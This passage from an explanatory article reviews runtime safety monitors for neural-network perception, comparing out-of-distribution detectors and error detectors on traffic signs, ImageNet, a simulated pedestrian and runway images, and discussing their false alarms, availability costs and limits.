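Many of the low scores came from false alarms. ODIN flagged every Belgian sign, but also 99% of the ordinary German ones, possibly because of its threshold. The test used a temperature of 1,000, which squeezes all the scores into a narrow band just above 1/43, or 0.0233. The threshold was 0.0237, so a tiny difference between the training images and new ones could push the scores of nearly all the new ones below it.

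On traffic signs, ALOOC caught 71% of the unusual images in both snow and fog, but it flagged none of the ordinary images in the snow test and 93% of them in the fog test. The ordinary images came from the same collection both times, so the weather cannot easily explain the difference, which probably depended heavily on how the monitor was set up.

The monitors also made the system worse on ordinary images. For German signs, the MCC of the classifications fell from 0.96 with the network alone to between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor. For CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. Monitoring took about 96% of the processing time.

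These results apply to methods from 2018 to 2020 on a small network. Ferreira and colleagues also set every threshold using only ordinary images, whereas ODIN's developers had calibrated it with unusual ones. Using only ordinary images made the test harder but more realistic, because engineers do not know in advance which unusual images a machine will receive.

### Better detection of unusual images

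Researchers now compare such methods on a shared set of tests called OpenOOD. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tests an improved box method on it. The monitor examines several layers, and one version counts how many values are out of range instead of giving only a yes or no.

OpenOOD's main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unusual image gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Random scoring gives 50%. A second measure is the share of ordinary images that the monitor flags when engineers set it to catch 95% of the unusual ones. The table shows both for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

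| Method | AUROC, very different images | False alarms | AUROC, similar images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax confidence | 85% | 51% | 76% | 66% |
| ODIN | 89% | 44% | 75% | 73% |
| Improved box method | 95% | 22% | 79% | 66% |
| SCALE, which adjusts values inside the network | 97% | 17% | 81% | 60% |

All four methods, including ODIN, do much better than random on these tests, so the 2021 conclusion does not hold for data-based monitors in general. But even SCALE has to flag 60% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the unusual images that resemble them. Yahiaoui and colleagues add that no method has been the best on every dataset and network.

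AUROC also does not measure how well a monitor performs at a particular threshold, and a monitor in use needs one. *TERMon* (2026) reports a test with the false alarm rate fixed at 1%. A standard detector using eight measurements from inside the network caught only 4.9% of the unusual images, which were photographs of house numbers. With 232 measurements, it caught 5.4%.

Combining alarms over time can help detect lasting changes. TERMon's own monitor flagged 13.6% of the house numbers and 1.03% of ordinary images. At those rates, 100 images would produce about 14 alarms after a lasting change and about one under normal conditions. A monitor that counts alarms could therefore detect fog or a dirty lens, but not a pedestrian whom the network overlooks for half a second.

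### Unusual images and wrong answers

The machine needs to know whether the network's answer is wrong, which is a different question from whether the image is unusual. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs that a network f handles correctly its "model scope":

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the right answer for input x. An ideal monitor would reject everything outside D. A monitor that rejects unusual images instead makes two kinds of mistake.

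A monitor that rejects unusual images also rejects correct answers when the network classifies those images correctly. In one example, a network classified 94% of its test images correctly, and still 80% after the researchers doubled their brightness. If the monitor treats the brighter images as unusual, four out of five of its alarms on them are unnecessary. It is also unclear whether the monitor should treat them as unusual, because brightness varies continuously.

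A detector of unusual images also accepts the network's wrong answers about ordinary images. To measure this, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using the known labels of each dataset. They tested it on 27 datasets with two networks, for a total of 54 scenarios. When the unusual images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were distorted or adversarial. They also compared six real monitors, whose ranking depended on whether the task was to detect unusual images or the network's errors.

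Methods designed for unusual images can do worse than plain softmax confidence at finding errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports this for methods that use the network's internal values. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat simple confidence. In the tests reported in *ShiftGuard* (2026), supplementing a confidence score with a measure of distance from the training data made error detection worse.

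The errors in that last test suggest why. The network most often mistook dogs for cats and cats for dogs. An ordinary photograph of a dog is close to the training data, so its distance from that data gives little warning, but the confidence score often falls when two classes are similarly likely. A wrong answer can still get a high confidence score, so *A Canary in the Neural Mine* adds a signal for images that are untypical of the class the network chose. This signal helps most when the confidence scores are poor.

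### Measuring benefit and cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that apply to the whole machine:

- Safety Gain is the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it.
- Residual Hazard is the average safety with a perfect network minus the average safety with the real network and its monitor.
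- Availability Cost is the average useful work without the monitor minus the average useful work with it.

If every wrong answer is equally dangerous and every rejected correct answer is equally costly, engineers can calculate all three by counting images. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and the monitor flags 60 of the wrong answers and 180 of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
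|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The Safety Gain is 60/1,000, or 6%. The Residual Hazard is 4% and the Availability Cost is 18%. Of the 760 accepted answers, 40 are wrong, or 5.3%. A monitor that flagged 240 images at random would catch about 24 errors and leave 76 among the accepted answers, so their error rate would stay at 10%. The real monitor therefore nearly halves that rate, although three out of four of its alarms are false.

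Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the machine responds to an alarm. If it checks again with a better sensor, 180 false alarms may be acceptable, but not if it brakes hard each time.

#### A simulated pedestrian

Counting images can give a very different result from counting accidents. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency braking relied on a pedestrian-detection network. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They distorted the camera images in twelve ways, including smoke, rain and sun glare. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if a detected object appeared too suddenly.

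| What the researchers counted | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors on individual images, with few false alarms. However, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much because the first alarm ended the run. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 6.5% of images and these alarms are independent, it stops half of all cars within about ten images. The researchers chose this simple monitor to demonstrate the measures.

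A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another example, a drone had to make an emergency landing in a city, and a monitor rejected landing sites that appeared to contain a road or a building. When the monitor rejected a good site, sometimes no other site was available, and the drone had to come down by parachute wherever it was.

### A runway test in 2026

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first was a classical rule that checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits of a normal approach. The second flagged images with extreme brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. The third was a box monitor on values from the network's final layer.

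The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. By a strict standard for locating the runway, the network made an error on 20.2% of them. The percentages below follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Images flagged | Errors caught | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach rule | 20% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 19.9% |
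| Box | 11% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 17.7% |

Flagging a given percentage of images at random would, on average, catch the same percentage of errors. The check of image properties did barely better than that, while the box monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random flagging would have. The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, but random flagging at the same rate would have caught 41%. Errors were only slightly less common among the images accepted with all three monitors than among those accepted with the box monitor alone.

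The result changed when Dario and colleagues distorted the images. With medium or strong blur, the check of image properties caught every error because it rejected every image. That is reasonable when a camera is out of focus, as long as the aircraft can manage without the camera. The box monitor did badly when the distortion severely disturbed the network. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images. The box monitor flagged 13% of all images but caught only 6% of the errors, fewer than it would have caught by flagging the same number of images at random.

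Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical systems. A survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, finds that no single monitor covers all the risks. Input monitors detect obvious anomalies but miss subtle ones, internal monitors often need a lot of computing power, and output monitors are less reliable because the network is overconfident. Of the 16 methods in the survey's overview, only one specifically targets missed objects, the most dangerous error in the pedestrian example.

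### Simplicity, independence and a case for using them anyway

A data-based monitor has only some of the simplicity and independence of a classical one. The box method's test is short enough to verify, since it compares each value with two limits. But engineers cannot verify the assumption behind it, that the network is right when its values are in range. ALOOC is not even simple in construction. In the 2021 benchmark, it used about 99 megabytes of memory to check a network that used 4 megabytes.

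An input monitor is independent because it does not use the monitored network, but according to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, this also makes it harder to predict which images the network will get wrong. Internal and output monitors have more information about the network's behaviour, but that information comes from the calculation that may be at fault.

All three types also learn from the same data as the network. If the people who labelled the images often overlooked pedestrians in deep shadow, the network learns to ignore such pedestrians and the monitor treats the images as normal. Guérin and colleagues found a partial remedy in building the monitor only from training images that the network gets right. This raised the box method's average recall from 75% to 77% and slightly lowered its precision. It does not help with the shadow example, because the network agrees with the wrong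 labels. As with Knight and Leveson's separately written programs, engineers have to measure how often the monitor and the network fail together.

A monitor can be useful without being simple or independent. In the worked example, the monitor flagged 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones, and that difference alone made the accepted answers more reliable. A monitor can provide this benefit without a proof about the network, but only if the machine can respond safely to an alarm and the test images resemble those it will process in use.

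The last condition is difficult to meet for unfamiliar inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that engineers can measure such a monitor's false alarm rate but not its absolute detection rate, because nobody has a representative collection of everything unfamiliar. Engineers can, however, estimate the effect of some simpler checks. Suppose a network is meant only for German roads, half of its uses outside its intended conditions happen abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those. The check then catches 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of all uses outside the intended conditions. Engineers could include that figure in a safety case and add a data-based monitor as extra protection, without claiming a detection rate for it.
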